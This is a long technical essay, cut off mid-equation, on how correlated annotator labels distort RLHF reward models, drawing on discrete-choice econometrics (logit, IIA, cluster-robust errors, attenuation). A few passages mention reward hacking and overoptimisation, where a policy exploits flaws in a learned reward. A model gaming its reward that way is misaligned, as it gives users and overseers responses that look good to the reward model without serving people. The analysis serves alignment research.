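# Correlated Annotator Errors in Reward Models and the Econometrics of Discrete Choice

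## How preference labels become a reward, and three ways they depend on each other

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses. Developers train it on preference labels. Each label records an annotator's choice of the better of two responses to a prompt. From thousands of labels, the reward model learns to give higher scores to the kind of response people pick. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

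The usual way of fitting a reward model treats every label as an independent draw governed by one reward that all annotators share. But real labels are clustered. One annotator may supply hundreds of them, several annotators may judge the same prompt, and annotators from one country may share assumptions about what a polite answer looks like. Economists met this problem in the 1970s when they began modeling how commuters choose between car and bus, and their basic formula is the same one reward models use.

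### From labels to a policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides the training into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on prompts with good human-written answers. They then collect comparisons between responses and fit the reward model. Finally, they adjust the language model, called the "policy" in this setting, to produce higher-scoring responses. The second stage uses comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an ideal one, and because qualities like tone have no single correct answer.

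The running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma; GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The training set records the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not whether the annotator knew the right name or just liked the longer, more careful answer. Econometricians call such missing information an unobservable.

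To score a response y to a prompt x, the reward model converts the pair into a long list of numbers, φ(x, y), and a final layer turns the list into one score, r(x, y). For two responses A and B the fit assumes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)])).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Training adjusts the network to maximize the sum of the log-probabilities of all recorded choices. Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and the product is the joint probability of the labels only if the labels are independent given the rewards. This standard fit, which combines all annotators' labels, is the pooled logit.

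Pooling also discards which annotator made each choice. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give each annotator a separate utility and show that the loss depends on the choices only through the share, averaged over annotators, that favor A over B. There may be no reward that fits these averages. In the paper's smallest example, the first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each two times in three. Differences in a single score must sum to zero around this loop, but the log-odds sum to 3 log 2.

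The last stage optimises the policy with a penalty. A policy that chased reward alone would drift towards odd responses that the imperfect reward model happens to overrate, so developers charge it for leaving a reference model, typically the fine-tuned model from the first stage. The objective is

expected reward − λ · KL(π, π_ref),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average log-ratio between the policy's probabilities and the reference model's, and λ sets the price. The optimum has a closed form:

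π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).

Z(x), the sum of the numerator over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. π_opt is optimal because the objective for any policy π can be written as λ log Z(x) − λ · KL(π, π_opt), and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same. In practice, developers approximate π_opt with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation, which changes the language model in small steps.

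When λ is small, the exponential amplifies reward errors. The policy's odds of producing response A rather than B equal the reference odds times exp([r(x, A) − r(x, B)]/λ). Suppose a flaw in the labels raises the reward difference by 0.2. If the choice was even, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A rises only from 50 to 55 per cent, but with λ at 0.1 the policy's odds are multiplied by more than seven.

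Direct preference optimisation, a popular method, skips the separate reward model. It solves the formula above for r and puts the result into the Bradley-Terry model, where Z(x) drops out because both responses answer the same prompt. As Liu and colleagues point out, the method still assumes one scalar utility with the Bradley-Terry link. It therefore shares any flaws in how reward modelling treats the labels.

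### Random utility and the logit

Economists derive the Bradley-Terry formula from a random utility model, in which a person picks the option with the highest utility and the analyst sees only part of that utility. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000), a background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, contrasts two readings of the randomness. The psychologists who built the first such models took individual choice to be intrinsically probabilistic, whereas McFadden treated it as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst doesn't know about people and options. McFadden's reading raises a problem for annotation, because if "noise" is whatever the dataset fails to record about an annotator, there is no reason to expect it to be drawn anew for each label.

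The derivation itself is short, and Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, goes through it step by step. Let the utilities be v(A) + ε(A) and v(B) + ε(B), where the v's are the part the analyst models and the ε's are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, which has P(ε < t) = exp(−e^(−t)). Write d for v(A) − v(B). The person picks A when ε(B) < ε(A) + d. Fix ε(A) at some value t: the chance that ε(B) falls short of t + d is exp(−e^(−(t+d))). Now average over t, using the Gumbel density e^(−t) · exp(−e^(−t)):

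P(A) = ∫ e^(−t) · exp(−e^(−t) · [1 + e^(−d)]) dt.

Substituting s = e^(−t) turns this into the integral of exp(−s · [1 + e^(−d)]) over positive s, which equals 1/(1 + e^(−d)), the Bradley-Terry model with v in place of r. The largest of several independent Gumbel draws is also Gumbel, so the same argument extends to any number of options, and the probability of picking option j is exp(v(j)) divided by the sum of exp(v) over all options. Replacing the Gumbel noise with normal noise gives the probit model.

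Econometricians call the two-option case the binary logit. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, writes it as a function of β · (z₁ − z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are the attributes of the two alternatives and β is the vector of weights to estimate. The reward model has the same form, with φ(x, y) in place of attributes such as travel times and fares, and its final layer in place of β. Koyejo's Stanford course slides, *Human Preference Models*, equate utility in choice models with reward in reinforcement learning.

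The papers that brought the Bradley-Terry formula into language-model training hardly discuss what it assumes about annotators. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) describe a model in which each response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the response with the higher biased value. Bradley-Terry follows if the difference between the two biases is drawn independently from a logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair. Independence implies that an annotator who overrates long answers in one comparison is no more likely than anyone else to do so in the next.

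Sun and colleagues also stress how sparse the data are in reward modelling. A public arena had over 1.7 million comparisons to rank 130 language models, whereas in reward modelling a response typically appears in a single comparison. The network has to use the features in φ to generalize from one prompt to others, so a bias correlated with a feature such as length also carries over to other prompts.

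### Red buses and blue buses

In the logit, the ratio of the probabilities of two options is exp(v(A) − v(B)), whatever other options are available. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. The standard counterexample, which Heckman credits to McFadden and others to Gérard Debreu, concerns commuters who split evenly between the car and a red bus. Suppose the bus company paints half its buses blue. Nobody cares about the colour, so half the commuters should still drive and a quarter should take each kind of bus. But the blue bus has the same v as the red one, so the logit gives each of the three options a third. The predicted share of drivers falls from a half to a third, and it would fall further with each new colour.

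The problem comes from the logit's assumption that noise is independent across options. A commuter with an unrecorded reason to like the red bus, such as a stop outside the front door, has the same reason to like the blue one, but the logit models it as two independent draws.

Two near-identical responses to a prompt are like the two buses. With only two responses per query, a failure of the assumption can go unnoticed because there is no third response to change the odds between them. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) reports an experiment in which a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's responses to GPT-3.5's, and reward models trained on pairs correctly scored GPT-4's higher. With four responses per training query, the learned reward was higher for GPT-3.5's responses, even though most annotators still preferred GPT-4's.

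Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) observe in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that, for reward models, IIA also amounts to assuming a single utility function for all users. A person's earlier choices don't change the logit model's prediction of their next one.

### What sits behind a single label

Take a prompt in which an employee wants help with an email that turns down a request from the boss. Response A is three blunt sentences. Response B is long and deferential, and cites a clause of labour law that doesn't exist. The label depends on the sign of the annotator's latent utility difference, A minus B, which splits into five parts:

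D = [r(x, A) − r(x, B)] + annotator term + prompt term + group term + noise.

The bracket is the target, which for most corrections in the literature is average utility, the mean over the target population of each person's utility for a response. Suppose people who knew the clause was invented would favour A by 0.4 on average. This annotator likes long answers on any topic, giving an annotator term of −0.3. The invented clause looks genuine and nobody has time to check it, so everyone who labels this pair leans towards B, giving a prompt term of −0.6. Annotators from a workplace culture where it is rude to be blunt with a superior also lean towards B, giving a group term of −0.2. The noise is everything that is a one-off, such as a slip of the mouse or a distraction halfway through response B.

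The three middle terms bring the difference before noise to −0.7, which lowers the annotator's chance of picking A from about 60 per cent to 33 per cent.

The pooled logit includes all three in the noise and treats them as drawn independently for each label. But this annotator's taste for length affects every label they give where the two responses differ in length, and the fake clause affects every label on this pair. More annotators would help with the taste for length, since other people's tastes run the other way and tend to cancel it out, but not with the fake clause. 0.4 minus 0.6 is still negative, so a hundred annotators would on balance choose the worse email. Labels that share an unobservable form a cluster, and one label can belong to several clusters.

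The formula uses only differences, so any term that is equal for A and B cancels. A generous rater who adds two points to everything raises both responses equally, and a hard prompt, on which all responses are bad, lowers both. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) gives the extreme case, in which one judge likes every item and another dislikes every item, but they can still make identical choices. Generosity would need correcting if annotators gave scores from one to seven, but it doesn't affect comparisons.

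For the same reason, facts about annotators are worth recording only if they affect the two responses differently. Cattelan analyses data from 303 students in Vienna who compared six European universities, two at a time, as places to spend a semester. A student's age cannot enter the model on its own, because it is the same for both universities in every comparison. The languages a student speaks can enter, because they can favour one university over the other. Good Italian raised the worth of Milan by 1.00 on the model's scale and good Spanish raised that of Barcelona by 0.83, while good English raised that of London by only 0.14. Likewise, an annotator's general strictness does not explain which response they prefer, but strictness about missing citations explains a great deal when only one response has citations.

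A hard prompt can still make the labels less reliable if it makes the responses difficult to tell apart. Annotators then guess, the real difference in reward shrinks relative to the noise, and the choices move towards 50/50. Liu and colleagues describe a common way to model this for people, in which each annotator has a reliability parameter β that multiplies the reward difference before it enters the logit. A low β moves that annotator's choice probabilities closer to 50% without biasing them towards either response.

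### Three correlations

The word "correlated" covers three different things in this literature, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

One kind of dependence is the correlation between a single person's utilities for different responses. Someone who values deference and rates one deferential email highly will probably rate another highly too. This is the bus problem, and it is what Cherapanamjeri and colleagues mean by "correlated" in their title. The correlation exists at a single moment, even if the person never labels anything again.

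Another kind of dependence is the correlation between one annotator's successive labels, which arises because tastes and habits last. Econometricians call several choices by the same person a panel; for preference data, the plain name is linked labels. Some labels are linked because of the interface. Developers often ask for a ranking of several responses and then split it into pairs, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes. A ranking of four responses yields six labels. Six independent labels could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 rankings exist, so some of the labels are determined by the others.

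Different annotators' labels on the same item can also be correlated, as when people who had never met all fell for the fake clause. This correlation is what their judgments still have in common after subtracting the target difference. Agreement alone doesn't prove it, because annotators will also agree on A if A is better, and that agreement is the signal the reward model is supposed to learn.

Two hypothetical datasets show how these three kinds of dependence differ. In the first, a lab hires ten thousand annotators, takes one label from each and never repeats a prompt. This rules out correlation between one annotator's successive labels and between different annotators' labels of the same item, but each person's utilities for similar responses remain just as correlated. In the second, one annotator labels everything. The labels all share that person's tastes, but there is no second annotator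 whose labels could correlate with theirs.

The first two kinds of dependence are confused partly because a single cause can produce both. Heckman works out the case in which people differ in the weight they put on each attribute. When one person compares option 1 with option 2 and option 1 with option 3, the covariance of the two utility differences has two terms. One comes from the person's weights and depends on how the attributes differ in each pair. The other comes from the noise in option 1, which appears in both comparisons. If the second comparison instead uses another prompt with new responses, the noise term disappears but the weight term remains. The weight term can be negative. For example, an annotator who prefers long answers chooses A when A is longer and B when B is longer, so their recorded choices of "A" and "B" may look random.

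Statistical models can also capture one kind of dependence and miss a related one. Cattelan discusses an early model by Lancaster and Quade (1983) that allowed a judge's repeated verdicts on the same pair to be correlated but treated that judge's verdicts on different pairs as independent. Later models give each judge a random deviation for each item, which correlates all of that judge's comparisons involving the item.

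### Taste and error

Whether a shared term belongs in the reward depends on whether it reflects taste or error. Taste heterogeneity means real differences in what annotators value, and a lab that wants average utility has to count it. A shared error is a mistake or distortion that pushes many labels the same way, and the lab would want to remove it. In the email example, the liking for length and the dislike of bluntness are tastes and the belief in the fake clause is an error, but all three appear in the dataset as a click on B.

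*Learning from Disagreement* (2026), on clinicians who override the advice of clinical software, distinguishes differences in preference from differences in competence. An annotator who prefers a formal tone to a casual one is expressing a legitimate preference. But suppose two clinicians reject a recommended SGLT2 inhibitor, a diabetes drug. One is a novice nurse practitioner who doesn't know the drug, and the other is an experienced internist who has seen that the patient's potassium is 5.6. Their recorded choices are identical, but they differ in competence rather than taste. The paper claims that current RLHF does not make this distinction. That is too strong, since the reliability parameter β is a crude measure of competence. However, a β that is fixed across prompts cannot describe a novice who is sound on most drugs and reliably wrong about one. This pattern becomes a shared error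 when many novices had the same training.

A third possibility is that the annotator had no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists three assumptions of the pipeline: that people have a preference about the response, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the truth when people disagree. Some labels reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak ones that the wording of the task helps to construct, and some reflect no preference at all. Labels of the last kind are harmless if they scatter randomly, but if annotators with no preference all fall back on the same habit, such as picking the longer response, their shared error looks like a consensus.

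Group terms are the hardest to classify as taste or error. A culture's dislike of bluntness is a taste, and it should count in the average in proportion to the share of the target population that has it. If three quarters of the annotators but only one quarter of the users come from that culture, the reward will give this dislike too much weight, even if every annotator labels honestly. We can't detect this from the labels alone; we also need to know who the annotators were and who the model is for.

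These distinctions lead to four views of how dependence affects the fitted reward. The mildest is that dependence only reduces precision. The labels still point to the right reward, but they carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent labels, called the effective sample size. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) both argue for a second view, that the pooled logit misweights people and so fails to recover average utility even with unlimited data. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues argue that choices between two responses cannot reveal how a person's utilities for different responses are correlated, however many choices a lab collects. The bleakest view is that shared errors are mistaken for preferences, because an error common to all annotators shifts the labels exactly as a real difference in reward would.

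## The view that dependence costs precision but not direction

The mildest of the four views treats all dependence between labels as only a loss of precision. Copying labels is the extreme case of dependence. If a lab copies every preference label ten times and refits the pooled logit, the fitted rewards stay the same, because multiplying the log-likelihood by ten doesn't move its maximum. But the reported standard errors shrink by a factor of √10, as if the lab had gathered ten times as much evidence.

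### Why the fit still converges

Take the features φ as given, so that training only has to find the weights β of the final layer. Write z for φ(x, A) − φ(x, B), let y be 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if not, and let p be the pooled logit's probability of A. The fit looks for the β at which the sum over all labels of

(y − p) · z

equals zero. This sum is the gradient of the log-likelihood, which statisticians call the score.

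If the pooled logit gives the right probability for each single label at the true β, then y − p has mean zero for any given z, and so does every term in the gradient sum. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means even when the terms are correlated, so the whole gradient has mean zero at the true β. Correlation only affects how far the gradient is from zero in a particular dataset. As the number of independent clusters grows, the average gradient converges to its mean. The log-likelihood is concave in β and has a single peak unless some features are redundant, so the estimate converges to the true weights.

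In *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, Cameron and Miller (2015) write that the simplest way to handle clustering in a logit is to assume that it leaves the formula for a single observation's probability unchanged. They warn that nonlinear models need stronger assumptions than linear regression for the estimates to stay consistent.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same distinction between precision and direction. They suppose that stressful working conditions affect a fraction f of the labels and raise the probability of choosing one kind of response by δ in those labels. The average label then shifts by fδ, which is three percentage points if f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15. This shift is the same whether the raters' labels are independent or strongly correlated, so correlation doesn't cause the bias.

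### The design effect

How much precision does clustering cost? Let each of G annotators give m labels. Each label has variance σ² and has correlation ρ, the intraclass correlation, with every other label by the same annotator. The variance of one annotator's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Independent labels would give mσ². The bracketed term is called the design effect in survey sampling. Dividing the number of labels by it gives the effective sample size.

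With 20 annotators, 2,000 labels each, and a ρ of only 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 1,999 × 0.02 = 40.98. The 40,000 labels are therefore equivalent to about 976 independent ones, and the true standard errors are 6.4 times the reported ones. Extra labels from the same people hardly help, because the effective sample size was already 803 at 200 labels each. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds G/ρ, which here is 20/0.02 = 1,000.

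Suppose the lab wants to know which of two models people prefer. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the rule of thumb that detecting a win rate δ away from one half takes about 2.63/δ² independent judgments, at the usual 5 per cent significance level and with a 90 per cent chance of success. By that rule, the lab could detect a win rate of 50.8 per cent with 40,000 judgments, but only one of about 55.2 per cent with 976.

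Lee adds that dependence between judgments can only reduce the effective sample size. It usually does, but it can also increase it. Suppose an annotator tends to favour whichever response is on the left, and the lab shows each model on the left exactly half the time. This bias cancels out across the annotator's labels, and the number of votes for either model varies less than it would if each vote were an independent coin flip.

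### Random assignment, and why it isn't enough

The design effect above applies to a simple average, such as a win rate. For the weight on a feature, such as length, the inflation also depends on how similar the feature differences are within a cluster. Cameron and Miller give the approximation

1 + ρ_z · ρ_u · (m − 1),

where ρ_u is the within-cluster correlation of the errors and ρ_z that of the feature difference. The result owes its fame to Moulton (1990), in *An Illustration of a Pitfall in Estimating the Effects of Aggregate Variables*. Moulton's data covered 18,946 workers in 49 American states, and the question was how state-level variables affect earnings. The errors had a within-state correlation of just 0.032. But a state-level variable is identical for everyone in the state, so ρ_z was 1, and with 387 workers per state the variance was 13.3 times the textbook figure.

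Preference data can be at the other extreme. If the lab shuffles the response pairs before assigning them, the length difference in one comparison doesn't predict the length difference in the same annotator's next one. Even if ρ_z is 0.01 rather than zero, the inflation for the 20 annotators falls from 41 to 1.4, and their 40,000 labels are equivalent to about 28,600 independent ones. If the lab sends code to programmers and medical questions to clinicians, ρ_z goes back up.

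Chetverikov, Hahn and colleagues (2023) prove a general version for linear regression in *Standard Errors When a Regressor is Randomly Assigned*. Suppose two labels by one annotator have feature differences z₁ and z₂ and errors u₁ and u₂. If the z's are independent of each other and of the errors, the expected value of z₁u₁z₂u₂ is E[z₁] · E[z₂] · E[u₁u₂]. When the z's have mean zero, this is zero however strongly the errors are correlated. The textbook standard error for that one weight is then valid, and the analyst doesn't need to know the form of the dependence. This is probably the best argument for ignoring annotator clusters entirely.

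This view assumes that errors are independent of the features, which fails when annotators' tastes differ. Suppose annotator j puts weight b_j on length, the average weight is b, and z is the difference in length between the two responses. The pooled model leaves (b_j − b) · z in the error. The gradient multiplies the error by z, which gives (b_j − b) · z². Shuffling the order of the responses changes the sign of z at random, but z² is never negative. An annotator who likes length more than average therefore pushes the estimated weight on length up in every comparison where length differs, whichever response is longer.

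Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, built a dataset to show that the usual diagnostics can mislead. It had 100,323 people in 100 clusters, and a coin flip decided who got a treatment. The treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the other half. The within-cluster correlation was 0.001 for both the errors and the treatment, so Moulton's formula implied essentially no correction. But the correlation of their product was 0.5. The standard error was 0.004 under the assumption that people were independent and 0.100 with clustering allowed for. If the clusters are annotators and the treatment is "A is longer", this is a labelling pool split between people who like long answers and people who don't. Chetverikov and colleagues find that in such cases it is enough to allow for clustering in the effects,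 which here are the annotators' slopes.

### Standard errors that allow for clusters

Econometricians rarely estimate ρ and plug it into a formula. They use the cluster-robust or "sandwich" variance, which works without any model of the correlation. For a pooled logit with annotators as clusters, the steps are:

1. Fit the model as usual and compute p for each label.
2. Multiply each residual y − p by that label's z.
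3. Add up these products separately for each annotator, giving one vector S per annotator.
4. Multiply each S by its own transpose and add the results over annotators to get a matrix B.
5. Compute H, the sum over labels of p(1 − p) · zzᵀ, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves.
6. Take H⁻¹BH⁻¹. The square roots of its diagonal are the standard errors.

The ordinary standard errors come from H⁻¹ alone. The difference arises in step 3. If an annotator's products are independent, they largely cancel and S stays small. If they tend to share a sign, as the (b_j − b) · z² terms do, they add up and S grows. Cameron and Miller point out that each annotator's contribution to B is a terrible estimate on its own. The method works only because it averages over many clusters.

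Cameron and Miller show that the rank of the estimated cluster-robust variance matrix is at most the number of clusters minus one. If a reward model's final layer has 4,096 weights and the data come from 20 annotators, the rank is at most 19, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 4,077 directions. A lab could still get a standard error for one named feature, such as length, but not a trustworthy error bar for the reward difference between two arbitrary responses.

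Labels also share prompts, as with the invented clause in the email example. To allow for both kinds of cluster, the analyst computes the variance three times, clustering by annotator, by prompt, and by each combination of annotator and prompt. The analyst then adds the first two and subtracts the third, so that the overlap isn't counted twice. Cameron and Miller warn against the common mistake of clustering by the combination alone. If each annotator labels each prompt once, every cluster then contains one label, and the correction has no effect. In data on trade between 98 countries, where each observation belongs to two countries, two-way standard errors were 36 per cent larger than one-way ones.

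The subtraction can produce a variance that is negative or implausibly small. MacKinnon (2026), in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, recommends computing the two one-way standard errors and the two-way one, and using the largest of the three.

Having few clusters is a more serious problem. Cameron and Miller put the threshold for concern somewhere between 20 and 50 clusters of equal size, and say that with fewer, a test with a nominal 5 per cent error rate may have a true error rate of 10 per cent. A better procedure is the cluster jackknife, which refits the model leaving out one annotator at a time and measures how much the estimates change. According to MacKinnon, it almost always gives more reliable tests than the standard formula in simulations.

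Unequal cluster sizes make the problem worse. MacKinnon compares two samples of 20 clusters, 19 of which have 500 observations each. Inference may be fine if the last cluster has 10 observations, but no method is reliable if it has 10,000, because that cluster then holds more than half the data. A crowdwork pool with one very prolific annotator would have the same problem. Unequal sizes also increase the design effect. If the 20 annotators still average 2,000 labels but the standard deviation across them is also 2,000, the effective sample size at ρ = 0.02 drops from 976 to about 494.

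### When to cluster at all

Abadie and colleagues argue against computing both clustered and unclustered standard errors and reporting the larger, because the two are suited to different questions. In their simulation, the population had only 100 clusters, and all of them were in the sample. Over 10,000 repeated samples, 95 per cent confidence intervals that ignored the clusters contained the true average effect 95 per cent of the time, while clustered intervals contained it every time and were about seven times too wide. If the 100 clusters had been a random draw from 1,000, the clustered intervals would have been correct. The sample looks the same in both cases, so the analyst cannot choose between the intervals without knowing how the sample was obtained.

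A lab with 20 annotators and millions of users should usually cluster standard errors by annotator, because it has sampled only a tiny fraction of the people it cares about. The exception is a reward that only has to represent the annotators themselves, such as a panel of 20 clinicians whose judgement defines the standard. The lab can then correctly ignore the clusters, as long as it assigns the pairs at random.

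Countries are a harder case, because a lab may recruit in every country it serves. In a revised version of the paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) study the link between college and earnings in a sample of 2.6 million Americans that covers every state. The standard error was 0.0012 without clustering, 0.0269 with clustering by state, and 0.0035 with a new formula that accounts for the sample including every state. The conventional correction, clustering by state, would have made the standard error almost eight times too large.

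### What optimisation does to an imprecise reward

The main objection to calling lost precision harmless is that a lab trains a policy on the point estimate, so whatever error is in its one dataset goes into the policy, whereas an economist with an imprecise estimate can report a wide confidence interval.

Suppose annotators' slopes on some style, say a chatty tone, have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 20 annotators, the average slope has a standard error of 0.5/√20, or about 0.11. Collecting more labels from each person doesn't reduce this error, because it only measures the same 20 people's tastes more exactly. About 320 independent labels would give the same precision, if each compared two responses that were one unit apart in style and equally likely to be chosen. With the KL penalty λ at 0.1, an error of one standard error multiplies the odds of the chattier response by exp(0.11/0.1),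 or about 3.

Before the lab hired raters, the error could have been in either direction. Once the labels are collected, its sign is fixed, and it shifts the policy the same way on every prompt where tone varies. It can also be as large as an outright bias. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, the three-point shift from stressed raters changes the fitted reward difference by 0.12.

If users are indifferent to tone on average and the tone of the reference model's responses is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, an error ε in the slope moves the policy's average tone by ε/λ, or 1.1 standard deviations for a typical ε. Users gain nothing from this shift, but it incurs a KL penalty of ε²/(2λ), an average utility loss of 0.06. The learned reward also overstates the policy's true reward by ε²/λ, which is positive whichever sign ε has, so the overestimate doesn't average out over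 datasets even though ε does. A loss of 0.06 is small, but a reward model has many features, and a hundred independent errors of this size would lower utility by about 6 units, enough to turn an even choice into a near certainty.

The same thing happens without further training when a lab samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Suppose true reward and error are independent and normal across the samples, each with standard deviation 1. With n = 100, the winner's learned reward is on average 3.5 above the mean, but half of that is error. Its true reward is on average only 1.8 above the mean, compared with 2.5 if the lab had used a perfect reward model.

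In this calculation, more selection still helps, but less than it appears to. However, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite synthetic experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the learned reward kept rising after the score from a larger "gold" reward model had begun to fall. Independent normal errors can't produce this reversal. The errors must get worse in the kinds of response that optimisation favours, so this simple loss of precision is not the whole problem.

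One popular defence is to train several reward models and average their scores, or to trust only the rewards on which they agree. This reduces errors that differ between training runs. Suppose the random seed contributes an error with standard deviation 0.2 and the choice of annotators contributes the 0.11 from above. Averaging five models cuts the total from 0.23 to 0.14, but adding more models cannot bring it below 0.11, because they all learned from the same 20 people. The models would also share this remaining error, so comparing their scores would not reveal it.

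Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and that both beat a single reward model. Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking, in which a policy scores well by exploiting flaws in the reward, because all the members made similar mistakes. The experiments don't show how much of the shared error came from the choice of annotators, since the members also had the same training examples and similar architectures.

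A lab could train each member of the ensemble on a different random resample of whole annotators, as econometricians do in a cluster bootstrap. The members' predictions would then differ where the annotators disagree, but their average would still have the overall bias of these 20 annotators.

### The reply: hire more annotators

Defenders of the precision view can accept all of this and answer that the remedy is to spread the same 40,000 labels over 2,000 annotators, with 20 labels each. At ρ = 0.02, the design effect falls to 1.38 and the effective sample size rises from 976 to about 29,000. In the chatty-tone example, the standard error from the choice of annotators falls from 0.11 to 0.011, and ordinary label noise adds about 0.01. A typical error then multiplies the policy's odds by about 1.16 instead of 3. The expected utility loss falls in proportion to the variance, to less than a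 fiftieth of what it was. Recruiting and training 2,000 people costs more than keeping 20, but defenders can treat this as a question of how to spend a label budget rather than a reason to give up the pooled logit.

This reply is right if the new annotators are independent draws from the target population, and it is why the number of annotators is more informative than the number of labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, where each group shares a vendor or region and ρ within the group is 0.1. Even with one label per rater, the effective sample size is about 48. With five such groups it cannot exceed 5/0.1 = 50, so a million more raters from the same five groups would add the equivalent of about two labels. The values are illustrative because, according to the paper, nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

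The other weak point is the assumption that the pooled logit gives the right probability for each individual label. If annotators have different slopes, the chance that a randomly chosen annotator picks A is an average of different logit curves, which is not itself a logit curve. So the differences in taste that still cause clustering after random assignment also undermine the proof that the fit converges to the right reward.

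## The view that pooled reward models misweight people

Differences in taste bias the pooled logit even when every label comes from a different person, so hiring more annotators doesn't remove the bias. The average of many people's logistic curves is flatter than the individual curves, which shrinks the fitted reward differences.

### Disagreement shrinks the fitted gap

Let a random person's utility difference between responses A and B be m + t, where m is the average gap and t is that person's deviation from it. Take t to be normal with variance s². Write F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) for the logistic curve. The share of labels that favour A is then the average of F(m + t) over people. This average has no closed form, but a good approximation takes three steps:

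1. Replace the logistic curve with a normal one. F(x) is close to Φ(cx), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and c = 16√3/(15π), or about 0.588.
2. Φ(c(m + t)) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z is below c(m + t), or equivalently that Z − ct is below cm. Z − ct is also normal, with variance 1 + c²s², so averaging over people gives Φ(cm/√(1 + c²s²)).
3. Switch back to the logistic curve, which gives F(m/√(1 + c²s²)).

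Since c² is about 0.35, the pooled logit fits a gap of roughly m/√(1 + 0.35s²). Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation". *Estimation of group means in generalized linear mixed models* (2019) credits the approximation to Zeger and colleagues (1988).

Suppose two pairs have the same average gap of 1. In the first, A corrects a mistake in B and everyone values the correction equally, so 73 per cent of labels favour A and the fitted gap is 1. In the second, A is blunt where B is tactful, and s² is 4, so about 31 per cent of people prefer B. The formula then gives a fitted gap of 0.65. (Numerical integration gives 0.61, with 65 per cent of labels for A.) People gain equally from A on average in both pairs, but the fitted gap is only about two thirds as large when they disagree.

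This can reverse a ranking. If bluntness were worth 1.4 on average, with the same variance, its fitted value would be about 0.86. A reward model that learned the two values from separate pairs would score the correction higher than the bluntness, even though people would value the bluntness more on average.

### An old result about omitted variables

Econometricians learned about attenuation by studying omitted variables. In linear regression, leaving out a variable that is uncorrelated with the others only adds noise, but in a binary logit it also biases the other coefficients towards zero. *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model* (Cramer, 2005) traces the history of this result. Lung-Fei Lee noted the bias in 1982, and Yatchew and Griliches gave the first straightforward derivation in 1985. Gail and colleagues had already shown in 1984 that the problem arises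 even in randomised experiments. Shuffling the response pairs therefore doesn't remove the bias, although it greatly improves the standard errors.

Yatchew and Griliches start from the fact that a logit has no absolute scale for utility, so it fixes the variance of the noise at π²/3, about 3.29, and measures everything else relative to that. An omitted taste with variance s² raises the noise variance to 3.29 + s². Because the logit still fixes it at 3.29, every coefficient shrinks by a factor of 1/√(1 + s²/3.29). The constant multiplying s² is 1/3.29, or about 0.30, instead of 0.35, because this argument matches the variances of the two distributions and not the shapes of their curves. Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, ran 100 simulations in which the omitted variable had a variance of 3.29. The average factor was 0.664, compared with a predicted 0.70. A constant of 0.35 would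 give 0.68.

Cramer is not very concerned about this. When every coefficient shrinks by the same factor, their relative sizes and the ranking of cases by predicted probability stay the same. In the simulations, the average effect of a variable on the choice probability also hardly changed when the other variable was omitted. A developer could also undo uniform shrinkage by lowering the KL coefficient λ by the same factor.

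But shrinkage is uniform only if the omitted part has the same variance in every observation, as it does when each person only adds a constant of their own. Otherwise, as *Designs for generalized linear models with random block effects* (2014) points out, the shrinkage factor depends on the attributes, and no single adjustment works for all observations. In comparisons, a constant such as an annotator's generosity cancels, leaving taste for particular features. So s² is large for pairs that differ in a feature annotators value differently and small for the rest.

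### Whose tastes lose influence

Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias work out in *The Sign Estimator* how this affects different people. Give each person a vector of tastes b, so that their utility difference for a pair is b · z, where z is the difference in features. Let z be normal across pairs, with mean zero. With unlimited data, the pooled weights β satisfy

E[F(β · z) z] = E[F(b · z) z],

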